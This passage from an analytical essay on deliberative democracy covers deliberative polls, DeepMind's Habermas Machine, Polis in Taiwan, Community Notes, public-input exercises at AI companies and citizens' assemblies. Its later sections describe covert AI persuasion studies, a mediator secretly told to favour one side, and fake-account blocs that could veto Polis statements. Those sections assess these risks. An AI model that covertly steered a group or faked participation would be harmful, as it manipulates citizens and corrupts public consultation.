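| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

On refugees, both parties became more welcoming rather than meeting in the middle. The gap between them narrowed because the Republicans moved further, with their average falling from 7.05 to 4.72 while the Democrats' fell from 3.30 to 2.39.

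Participants with the most extreme opinions also moved towards each other on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would be expected even in the control group, since a person who answers 0 or 10 can only move inwards, but the participants moved significantly more than the control group did.

The briefing materials alone could not have done this. Fishkin and colleagues note that when researchers in earlier deliberative polls gave people the information without the discussion, opinions changed little or not at all. A government that wants the public's considered view on AI probably cannot get it by attaching a fact sheet to an opinion poll.

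### What was left a year later

People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas talking about politics may be unusual. To check this, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) compared participants with controls in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* They found no significant difference on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. The two groups were also about equally likely to think that their strongest opponents had good reasons for their views.

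The researchers then questioned both groups again. By July 2020, ten months after the event, the participants' opinions had moved most of the way back, and no effect remained when they were compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this hardly matters if the purpose is to advise a government, because the advice is what people thought while the arguments were fresh. This defence is fair if the government acts soon, but less convincing for an AI law that has to survive several elections, since the public that must live with the law may never share the participants' view.

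The weekend seems to have had a lasting effect on participants. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and by 28.2 points among the participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which the weekend led people to follow the campaign more closely, learn more about politics and think their opinions were worth listening to.

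Their estimates support only part of this explanation. If the difference came from people switching between the two candidates, Biden's share was about 12 points higher among participants than among controls. In the statistical model, changes of opinion during the weekend account for about 2 of those points. Following the campaign and knowing more made people more likely to vote, but had no significant effect on whether they intended to vote for Biden. Most of the gap therefore remains unexplained, and some of it may come from unmeasured differences between the groups.

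### Extreme groups and confident speakers

The best-known argument against deliberation is that talking makes people more extreme. If most members of a group lean towards stricter gun control, they may favour it even more strongly after an hour's discussion. In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this group polarisation and describes it as a striking and neglected problem. He argues that it happens because a group that leans one way hears more arguments for that side, and because members who want approval adjust their views to match the others.

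Deliberative polls work against both causes. The briefing and the expert panels supply arguments the group might not have thought of, and nobody has to reveal a final opinion to the others. Across 21 deliberative polls, mostly in the United States and Britain, small groups moved further in the direction they already leaned on only about 45% of issues. They also moved towards the initial views of men, richer people and better-educated people slightly less than half the time. If confident men, or confident richer or better-educated people, had been winning others over, that figure should have been well above half.

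This does not rule out dominance altogether, because the influence of a persuasive talker whose opinions are unrelated to sex, income or education would not show up in such figures. The results also may not carry over to citizens' assemblies, whose members have to agree on a text and often know how the others will vote. According to Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, who built the AI mediator described below, research on assemblies has found that they can make opinions more alike or drive them apart, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

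In Dallas, average opinion moved left in four policy areas and right on the economy, so the format doesn't always favour one party. But every group received the same briefing, so we can't tell from the experiment how far the conclusions depended on who wrote the materials. The choice of briefing could matter a lot with AI, where experts disagree about basic facts. Researchers could test this by giving otherwise identical groups briefings from different committees.

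### An automated moderator

Flying hundreds of people to a hotel is expensive, and each small group needs a trained moderator. In 2021 the Stanford researchers ran a deliberative poll on climate and energy by video, with software moderating the groups. The poll had 962 participants in 104 groups and a control group of 661 (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*).

The software keeps a queue of speakers and limits each turn to 45 seconds. It prompts people who have said nothing and intervenes when someone is abusive. It leaves some decisions to the group, such as whether they have covered the arguments for and against a proposal, and polls the members before moving on. Participants rated it at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators. A fairer comparison would have randomly assigned participants to the two kinds of moderator.

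Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. Opinions on 22 of the 27 most polarised questions changed significantly compared with the control group. The results are similar enough to those from Dallas to suggest that deliberative polling can work without human moderators or travel.

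This experiment also gives some evidence that participants changed their minds in response to reasons. They became more likely to accept four factual statements about climate change, and the increase was largest among those who had been most opposed to climate policies. Each extra point of belief, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with a shift of about 0.35 points towards climate action among participants and 0.21 points among controls. This is only a correlation, and people may have come to like a policy first and then accepted the facts that supported it.

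### The Habermas Machine

The software in the climate experiment managed the conversation, while people supplied the content. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes text that a group might agree on. It is meant to find common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by Tessler and others, defines common ground as what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it.

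Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. The groups usually had five members, who never spoke to each other. They spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the procedure went as follows:

1. Each member privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons for it.
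2. A language model read the opinions and drafted many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the members the statements that did best.
5. The members ranked these statements themselves, and the winner went back to them for private written criticism.
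6. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members voted again.
7. Finally, they chose between the winners of the two rounds.

A language model often writes the same thing in slightly different words, so the simulated election needs a voting rule that can handle near-duplicates. Suppose three of five members prefer any of three similar statements to a fourth, but each has a different favourite among the three. The other two members prefer the fourth. A count of first choices would pick the fourth statement, with two votes, although it would lose 3–2 to any of the others. The Habermas Machine uses a voting rule that prevents this kind of vote-splitting.

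To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for the statements' greater length.

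This is a modest lead over randomly chosen participants, and a professional mediator might have done better than they did. Neither side's statements went through a round of criticism in this comparison. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes.

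The criticism round helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it longer, so the researchers ran another test in which some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements that used their criticisms above those that did not.

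### How much agreement did it produce?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. A five-person group scores 20 if it splits 3–2, 60 if it splits 4–1, and 100 if it is unanimous. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

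Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect, since agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But groups also seem to have converged when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. Mediation may therefore work whether a person or an AI does it, in which case using AI mainly makes it cheaper.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and by the researchers' measure the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. The weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. These figures don't show whether members of the minority felt that the group had heard them or simply gave in.

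The team then repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, had chosen to mirror the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that take up much of a real one.

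That omission limits what the experiments can show about informed judgment. The machine cannot check facts, so if the members of a group share a mistaken belief, it may produce a well-written statement that repeats it. The researchers also measured opinions immediately before and after the discussions. Given how much the Dallas participants' views had faded after ten months, it would be risky to assume that agreement from a one-hour session lasts.

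### Objections and newer systems

Some critics think the machine pursues the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine people's freedom to work out their own views. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends, which participants do not form by writing privately to a machine.

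Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a consensus, and that participants may endorse it because they think it is fair. This answers part of Volpe's objection. A statement that a group wants safety tests but is divided on a pause in AI training would be useful to a legislature. But the machine still picks statements by how much people will like them, so a vague sentence about balancing innovation and safety might do better than an honest account of the division.

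Palomo Hernández, in the same summary, objects that the design contains political choices. The voting rule can change which statement wins. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the developers tried maximising either the group's total approval or the approval of its least satisfied member in an earlier version of the machine. Suppose five people would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. The first wins on total approval, by 37 to 34, but the second wins on the approval of the least satisfied member. Participants who see only the winning statement would not know that a different rule would have chosen another.

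Many people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was to facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study measured their expectations, since it did not show them an AI system at work. If sceptics do stay away, an AI-facilitated assembly on AI policy would lose many of the people it most needs to hear from.

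*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the effort required of participants. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions quickly, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In the *Habermolt* system, an AI representative deliberates on each person's behalf. This could make a discussion among a million people practical, but the result would be closer to a sophisticated opinion poll than to the deliberation in Dallas, because those people would not have learned anything or weighed the other side's arguments themselves.

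### Could a mediator steer the group?

An AI mediator can influence a group without saying anything false, because it decides which statements people can vote on and can present one side's arguments more attractively. It can also do harm by accident. Tessler and others warn in an essay that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, so their simulated votes would count for less.

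Tessler and colleagues looked for bias in the virtual assembly and found that groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental bias in one system, although the sample was small. The result does not show what would happen if someone built a mediator to push a group towards a particular answer.

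Research on persuasion suggests that such a mediator could be effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

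Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a seemingly more comforting result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

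The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, whereas the open one could spend a whole conversation on it, so the difference between 1 and 21 does not show that secrecy makes persuasion fail. A deliberation is more like the open conversation in this respect, because people come to discuss one policy and read the mediator's text closely. A biased mediator could therefore persuade in secret, like the covert chatbot, while having people's full attention, like the open one. But members of a group can criticise the mediator's drafts and may notice if their arguments keep disappearing from them.

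The 21-point shift also casts doubt on opinion change as a measure of good deliberation. Republican support for repealing the Affordable Care Act fell by the same 21 points over the weekend in Dallas. A large shift could therefore come from a balanced discussion or from one persuasive chatbot, and readers can tell which only by examining the procedure.

*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) considers language models as expert advisers to assemblies and suggests using several that argue against each other. Špecián worries less about invented facts than about models imposing their values through emphasis and framing. The same safeguard could work for mediators. Models from rival developers could each draft statements, and members could vote on all of them without knowing which model wrote which. This would matter most when the subject is AI itself, because an assembly considering whether to delay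 a training run should not depend on a mediator from a company the delay might affect.

Opposing mediators would not help if all the models were biased in the same direction. Researchers could test directly whether a mediator can steer participants by giving some groups a neutral mediator and others one secretly instructed to favour a side, then comparing the groups' final opinions and asking whether anyone had noticed. Until researchers have done this with strong current models, organisers have little basis for telling the public that an AI mediator cannot steer them.

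### From informed opinions to better decisions

Deliberative polls give good evidence that ordinary people can absorb arguments from both sides and revise strong opinions. It is much harder to establish whether the revised opinions would lead to better policies. Participants in Dallas turned against a $15 minimum wage partly because it ignored differences in local conditions. That reason is sensible, but no one could check whether they had judged the wage's effects correctly.

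However, organisers can check some of the beliefs behind an opinion. They could ask participants for probabilities before and after a discussion, such as the chance that a company will report a serious AI accident within a year, and score the answers later. They could also give superforecasters' estimates to half the groups, chosen at random. If deliberation improved the Brier scores, that would be evidence that it makes people better informed about the future as well as more agreeable to each other.

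In deliberation about AI, the quality of the expert evidence may matter more than the quality of the discussion. The four statements in the climate experiment rested on decades of research. An assembly that relied on the LEAP panel's 2025 forecasts would have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, even if its members had deliberated well.

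## Deliberation software in public use

Researchers running an experiment can choose who takes part and what they discuss, but a government that puts deliberation software on a public website must work with whoever responds and then decide what to do with their answers. The longest national record of such public use comes from Taiwan, where volunteers and officials began using a program called Polis in 2015.

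### How Polis ranks statements

In Polis, participants write short statements and vote to agree or disagree with other people's. Nobody can reply to a statement, so anyone who dislikes one can only vote against it or write a better one. Audrey Tang, who helped introduce Polis in Taiwan and later became digital minister there, said this gives trolls much less reason to troll (*The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, MIT Technology Review, 2018).

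The votes form a large table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes how Polis fills the gaps with estimates, reduces the table to two dimensions so that each participant becomes a point on a map, and sorts nearby points into groups. Polis groups people by how they voted, regardless of their party or age.

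Polis then multiplies the shares of each group that agree with a statement. If 80% of one group and 75% of another agree, the statement scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If 95% and 30% agree, it scores 0.29 and ranks lower, however large the first group is. To avoid rewarding statements that hardly anyone has seen, the software adds one to the number of "agree" votes and two to the total, so a statement with three votes, all in favour, counts as 80% agreement rather than 100%.

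Multiplying the groups' levels of support gives even a small group something close to a veto. With four groups, a statement with 90% support in each of three groups and 10% in the fourth scores 0.07, while one with 75% support in every group scores 0.32. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, says this effect is meant to guard against the tyranny of the majority. It also warns that scores can vary a lot depending on how the software divides participants into groups.

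The formula has a less obvious effect when the groups differ in size. Blair and colleagues compare it with the rule in Remesh, another platform, which takes the lowest group's approval instead of the product. Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of each of two statements:

| Approval in group of 70 | Approval in group of 30 | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
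| 43% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Polis ranks the second statement higher, although most of the larger group did not approve of it. An official who reads "highest consensus" at the top of a Polis report might not expect that.

Blair and colleagues object more generally to relying on one set of groups. Suppose Polis divides people by whether they want to pause AI training, and 75% of each group like some proposal. The 25% who dislike it could all be workers whose jobs it threatens, but the score would not reflect that division. Their alternative takes each of the other statements in turn, measures support for the proposal among people who agreed with that statement and among those who did not, then averages the results. On data from French presidential elections and Polis conversations, their measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's method.

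### Uber in Taiwan

In 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. The government then asked the civic-technology community g0v (pronounced "gov zero") for a better way to consult the public, and its volunteers built vTaiwan. A ministry would bring a draft or a problem, people would discuss it online for about a month, and the most active participants would meet officials in a broadcast session. The ministry wrote the final text and answered the suggestions in writing.

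The best-known case began in the summer of 2015, when taxi drivers were fighting the arrival of Uber. According to MIT Technology Review, voters soon split into two groups, with the anti-Uber group about twice as large as the pro-Uber one. Members of both then wrote statements to win votes from the other side, on subjects such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements won nearly universal approval. Tang took them into talks with Uber, the taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted similar rules.

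Some of the seven were too vague to constrain anyone, such as the one asking for a fair regulatory regime. Others were specific enough to matter, with participants agreeing that private vehicles carrying passengers should be registered and that a driver should be free to work for several fleets and platforms. The case is good evidence that Polis can find terms both sides will accept, but weaker evidence that it influenced the government's decision, because the government needed a settlement with Uber anyway and might have reached a similar one through ordinary negotiation.

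### Did 80% of cases lead to government action?

Articles about vTaiwan often repeat the claim that 80% of its 26 cases led to government action. The earliest known version of this claim is in g0v's *vTaiwan 議題盤點* (2017), an inventory of topics that volunteers compiled. According to its entry for January 2017, 16 of 19 topics (84%) contributed to "decisive government action". The page's editing marks credit the line to "Audrey T".

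In 2018 Shuyang Lin, who co-founded the government's digital innovation office, gave the count as 20 out of more than 26 cases, in an article quoted by The Alternative UK's *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology*. That is at most 77%. By August the project's website had rounded it up to 80% of 26 cases. A newer page on the site, *Where do we go as a society?*, lists more than 28 cases and still gives 80%, now described as having led to "some decisive government action".

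Other writers made stronger versions of the claim. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, from a book that Tang co-wrote, says 80% of 28 issues led to "legislative action". Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) says the government executed over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, says the platform helped people craft 26 pieces of national legislation, which treats every case as having produced a law. The Tyee (2020) reported only around a dozen laws and regulations in force, with more waiting.

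So the figure comes from the organisers, and the 2017 inventory neither names the 16 successes nor defines "decisive". The definition makes a big difference. In spring 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to settle a four-year-old dispute over selling alcohol online. They proposed that customers pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores, where staff could check that they were not children. The government sent parliament a bill based on this proposal, but a new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. Whether the case counts as a success depends on whether sending a bill to parliament is enough or people had to be able to buy alcohol online.

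A high success rate would also not show that vTaiwan caused the successes. In g0v's *vTaiwan 外媒採訪常見 QA*, a collection of answers for foreign journalists, a volunteer named Billy attributes the early results to Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who had asked g0v for the platform. She chose bills she wanted passed, gave them to vTaiwan, and used her power to push the results through the ministries. Many of those bills would probably have succeeded without consultation. Estimating vTaiwan's effect would require comparing them with similar bills that the same minister backed but did not send to vTaiwan.

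The early cases also provide little evidence about Polis. The g0v inventory shows that the Uber consultation was the first case to use it, although the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* describes that consultation as the first test of the process. Before the consultation, the financial regulator had approved a rule on equity crowdfunding and parliament had passed an amendment to company law, both after discussion on vTaiwan.

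In the crowdfunding case, the inventory records that the ministry changed the limit on how much money a company could raise because participants had suggested it. This is a small change, but it is better evidence of influence than the 80% figure because it identifies what the officials did differently.

### What happened to vTaiwan

The government was never obliged to follow vTaiwan's recommendations. After 2016 it used the platform only for questions about the digital economy, and left out the bitter disputes over pensions and working hours. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" in 2018. Noveck quotes Hsu as later saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018.

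vTaiwan was smaller than its membership figures suggest. The 200,000 "users" that many articles mention were people on a mailing list, according to Participedia. vTaiwan's Polis discussions drew between 350 and 2,300 people. By December 2019, four to eight people attended the weekly meetings, which the pandemic then interrupted. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* found that the group had five to seven active volunteers, drew an average of about 50 people to each event, and received no direct government support. Its coordinator, Peter Cui, said the group had no figures on how many policies its work had directly shaped.

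In response to accounts of vTaiwan's decline, Tang says it became a laboratory while the state took over its methods. In 2015 the government opened its own platform, Join, where the responsible agency must give a reasoned reply to any petition with 5,000 supporters. The Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a petition by businesswomen for easier access to menstrual cups, which Taiwan had restricted as medical devices. It gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal. A network of civil servants also runs consultations modelled on vTaiwan. It had handled 60 cases by January 2020, about two a month, Tang said in an interview published by SayIt (2020).

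This is a fair reply on adoption, since Join has had far more users than vTaiwan ever did and its rules do not depend on one sympathetic minister. But the European Democracy Hub counted 13,853 proposals on Join by June 2022, of which only 289, or about 2%, had gained enough support to require a response. Officials can also respond with a well-argued refusal, so the number of responses is weak evidence of how often they changed their plans.

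### Scam advertisements and the 2024 assembly

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry tried a different design. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, asking for volunteers to discuss fake investment advertisements, many of which used AI-generated videos of famous people. It then picked about 450 volunteers to reflect the population. They met online for a day in groups of about ten, and the automated moderator from Stanford's climate experiment managed the discussion. Their proposals included requiring platforms to verify who had paid for an advertisement, and making platforms that failed to do so liable for victims' losses.

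Tang, who was digital minister at the time, reports that more than 85% of the participants were happy with the final package and the rest said they could live with it. Tang's accounts differ on when the law followed. In one, Tang says that the law regulated the advertisements two months after the assembly. In another, Tang dates an act on digital signatures to May and the main law, the anti-fraud act, to July. The main law therefore took about four months, which is still very quick, especially as no party had a majority in parliament.

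Tang also cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. If the figures are right, the law probably caused much of the fall, since a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. The figures don't show how much the assembly contributed. The ministry chose the subject because it already wanted to act on scams, and officials could have thought of verifying advertisers without the assembly. The assembly may have mattered most by showing legislators from rival parties that the public would accept strict rules for platforms. One way to check would be to ask those legislators how they would have voted without it.

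The law also covered much more than advertisements, so near-unanimity about that part did not mean that people had considered the rest. The vTaiwan volunteers thought parliament had given too little weight to human rights when it expanded the government's powers against fraud, and they held their own event about it in December 2024. They later submitted a proposal through Join that won enough support to get a follow-up meeting in October 2025.

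### Community Notes

Far more people have seen the results of bridging on the social network X than in any government consultation. X's Community Notes system lets volunteers write short notes under misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees.

X does not ask raters about their politics. The software infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, by modelling each rating as a sum:

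predicted rating = general leaning + match of viewpoints + the note's own quality.

The general leaning combines how generous raters are on average with how generous this rater is. The match is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints multiplied by the note's position, so it is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Only the last term determines whether the note appears, and it has to reach about 0.40 in the main version of the model.

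Suppose the general leaning is 0.3 and raters fall into two camps, at +1 and −1. A partisan note with a position of 0.3 and a quality of 0.2 gets a predicted rating of 0.8 from the first camp and 0.2 from the second. A less partisan note with a position of 0.05 and a quality of 0.45 gets 0.8 and 0.7. If nine in ten raters belong to the first camp, the notes' average ratings are close, at 0.74 and 0.79. But the algorithm attributes most of the partisan note's success to the mix of raters, and shows only the less partisan one.

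The notes that appear seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, the topic that researchers have checked most carefully. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024), in the medical journal JAMA, examined 205 notes about the vaccines and judged about 97% entirely accurate. Vaccines have a large scientific literature to check against, so this accuracy may not carry over to breaking news or to claims about a new AI model.

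The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% had not reached the public. Some deserved to fail, but others were probably accurate and lacked the required agreement between camps because one side disliked them. A similar filter applied to AI policy might produce nothing on the most heated disputes, such as how likely a catastrophe is.

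Notes also tend to arrive late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online*, compared posts that received notes with statistical estimates of how the same posts would have spread without them. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, which implies that roughly three quarters of reposting would normally happen before the note appears. In an earlier study of the system's introduction as a whole, Chuai, Tian and colleagues found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts, which they also attributed to notes coming too slowly.

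AI could speed up the writing of Community Notes. Since July 2025, X has let developers connect AI systems that propose notes, while people still rate them. This helps with posts that no volunteer has written about, but each note still has to wait for enough raters with different viewpoints, and thousands of AI-written notes could leave fewer raters for each one. Developers also have a reason to aim for notes that people find helpful, which may not always be the true ones. Given how persuasive current models are, researchers should check the accuracy of AI-written notes separately from their ratings.

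In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with a system similar to X's Community Notes, and it started with X's published algorithm. But Community Notes contributors assess statements that other people have already made. They do not weigh policy options, so the system could improve the public argument about an AI law without helping anyone decide what the law should contain.

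### Public input at AI companies

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in a 2023 exercise with about 1,000 participants, recruited to match the American adult population on characteristics such as age, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant therefore voted on roughly 3% of the statements. Because the software has to estimate nearly all the remaining votes, the concern about missing votes matters in practice.

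The researchers kept statements that scored well in both of the opinion groups Polis found, rewrote them as instructions and trained a small model on this "public constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list of principles, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It did not settle whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, because participants disagreed. In tests of language and mathematics, the resulting model did as well as a model trained on Anthropic's principles, and it showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories.

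Anthropic did not release that model as a product, but it added one principle, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, which came out in March 2024, and credited the exercise. The company has not used the method in any comparable way for its later constitutions, including the one from January 2026.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and said from the start that the results would not bind it. One team was made up of vTaiwan, Chatham House, a British policy institute, and the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit. It held online and in-person discussions about AI ethics and adapting AI to local needs. *Plurality* describes the project as a significant effort to revive vTaiwan, so it may have helped vTaiwan's volunteers more than it influenced OpenAI's models.

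OpenAI did not repeat the grants in that form, but it set up a small team to continue the work. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, then compared their judgments with the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. People mostly agreed with the rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others. This came closer to real influence than the grants did, because it led to specific edits in the Model Spec. But it was more like a survey than a deliberation, since participants did not have to work out their differences with one another.

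The Collective Intelligence Project calls its exercises "alignment assemblies". Besides the one at Anthropic, these include Taiwan's work on AI and a 2023 survey with OpenAI in which about 1,000 Americans ranked the AI risks that worried them most. The survey gave OpenAI a list of public concerns but no rule it could build into a model. In none of these cases did a company let the public decide whether to release a model or delay a training run. Participants discussed how a model should talk to its users, an issue on which a company can easily make concessions.

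The vTaiwan volunteers got somewhat closer to legislation. In March 2025 they presented findings from a discussion of AI governance to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission, and they say that some of their feedback appeared in its recommendations on a draft AI law. Parliament passed the law that December (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*). Tracing any influence on the law would require comparing the draft with the final text clause by clause.

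### AI summaries in a Kentucky county

Open consultations can produce more statements than any official will read, and language models are well suited to sorting and summarising them. In February and March 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, a very high turnout for a place of that size. They submitted about 4,000 usable statements through Polis and cast more than a million votes. A tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used a language model to group the statements by topic and summarise where people agreed.

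More than half of the statements had at least 80% agreement. That is encouraging in a divided country, but it is partly a result of the question, which let residents support more medical specialists and less traffic without saying what they would give up to pay for them. The results went to volunteers working on a long-term plan for the county, so nobody had to make an immediate decision based on the summaries. The exercise shows that a small local government can run a consultation of this size in about a month. It is too early to know whether it will change what the county builds.

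Summaries can also introduce mistakes. The vTaiwan volunteers once used AI to remove offensive wording from participants' statements. The AI replaced a Mandarin word that can mean either a driver or someone who collects cash for fraudsters with a phrase meaning "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused local people. The volunteers now ask participants to vote on whether AI summaries represent them correctly. Fifty people at an event can do that easily, but a county with 4,000 statements would have to check a sample.

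### Who takes part, and who might cheat

Participants in an open consultation select themselves. People at vTaiwan's recent events were mostly between 20 and 40, well educated and comfortable with technology. Bridging helps a little because even a small group can block a statement, so the anti-Uber side could not dictate the result despite its larger numbers. But no formula can include the views of people who never heard about the consultation. If all participants hold similar views, Polis will still divide them into groups and report the statements that bridge those groups.

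Participedia suggests that self-selection may be acceptable when the aim is to hear from people who know or care about a subject. That seems right for finding problems in a draft law, since a taxi driver may spot a loophole that a random sample would miss. But self-selection is not a good basis for claiming that "the public" accepts a certain level of risk from AI. Texting randomly chosen people, as Taiwan has done, is much better for that purpose, even though most recipients ignore the message.

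Cheating is a growing concern, since AI agents can now write plausible statements and vote on thousands more. A coordinated bloc would find it hard to push its favourite proposal to the top of a Polis ranking, because other groups could vote it down. Blocking a proposal might be much easier, because if enough fake participants voted alike, the software could treat them as a separate group, and the product rule would then give them a veto. Community Notes is vulnerable to a slower attack, in which accounts build a rating history that places them in the opposite camp before they start to support their own side's notes. Random invitations offer better protection, because an attacker cannot choose to receive one.

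Organisers could also bias the result without fake accounts. They write the first statements, remove statements they consider abusive or repetitive, and decide when to close the vote. Publishing the anonymised votes and every removed statement would let outsiders rerun the ranking with different groups, as Blair and colleagues did with existing Polis data.

### When nobody follows up

Many consultations fail after the voting, for reasons that have little to do with software. Madrid's platform, Decide Madrid, attracted almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals, but Noveck says only one proposal became policy. People then stopped signing up. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that a government that keeps ignoring such advice will appear to be "openwashing", or pretending to be transparent.

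Volunteers drew different lessons from vTaiwan's experience. Billy thinks technology only ever played a supporting role, and the results depended on a politician willing to take responsibility for them. Another volunteer, Lisa, worried that the project relied too much on ministers and wanted it to become independent, with enough participants that no government could ignore it. The project's later history mostly supports Billy's view, because it became independent when the government withdrew its support, and the number of participants fell.

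A binding duty to respond, like the one on Join, is a partial remedy that doesn't depend on a particular minister. Before consulting the public, an AI company could accept a similar duty by naming the rules it is willing to change and promising to publish its reasons for each proposal it rejects. OpenAI did part of this in its 2025 exercise by explaining which changes it had and had not adopted. But the company still chose the questions and judged the answers, and it did not have to commit to asking again.

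## Citizens' assemblies and what governments did with their advice

The organisers of a citizens' assembly pick its members by lot and give them days to study the subject. This makes its advice harder for officials to dismiss than the results of an online consultation, whose participants choose themselves. But most assemblies can only advise. In Ireland, an assembly's advice led to a referendum that changed the constitution. In France, the members of a climate assembly rated their government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

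### From invitation to official reply

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for organisers, divides the work into stages before, during and after the meetings. A public authority usually commissions the assembly and sets its question, budget and timetable. In Ireland, commissioning one requires a resolution of parliament. The organisers then invite thousands of randomly chosen people and select members from those who volunteer through a second, weighted draw, so that the assembly resembles the population.

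The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures for these two draws. The centre, at a Swiss technical university, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. It wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177, or 2.5% of those invited, offered to attend for four days.

About 49% of these volunteers had a degree, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The weighted draw lowered the share to 37.5% among the 40 people who took part. A volunteer without a degree had roughly a 28% chance of a seat, compared with roughly 17% for a volunteer with a degree.

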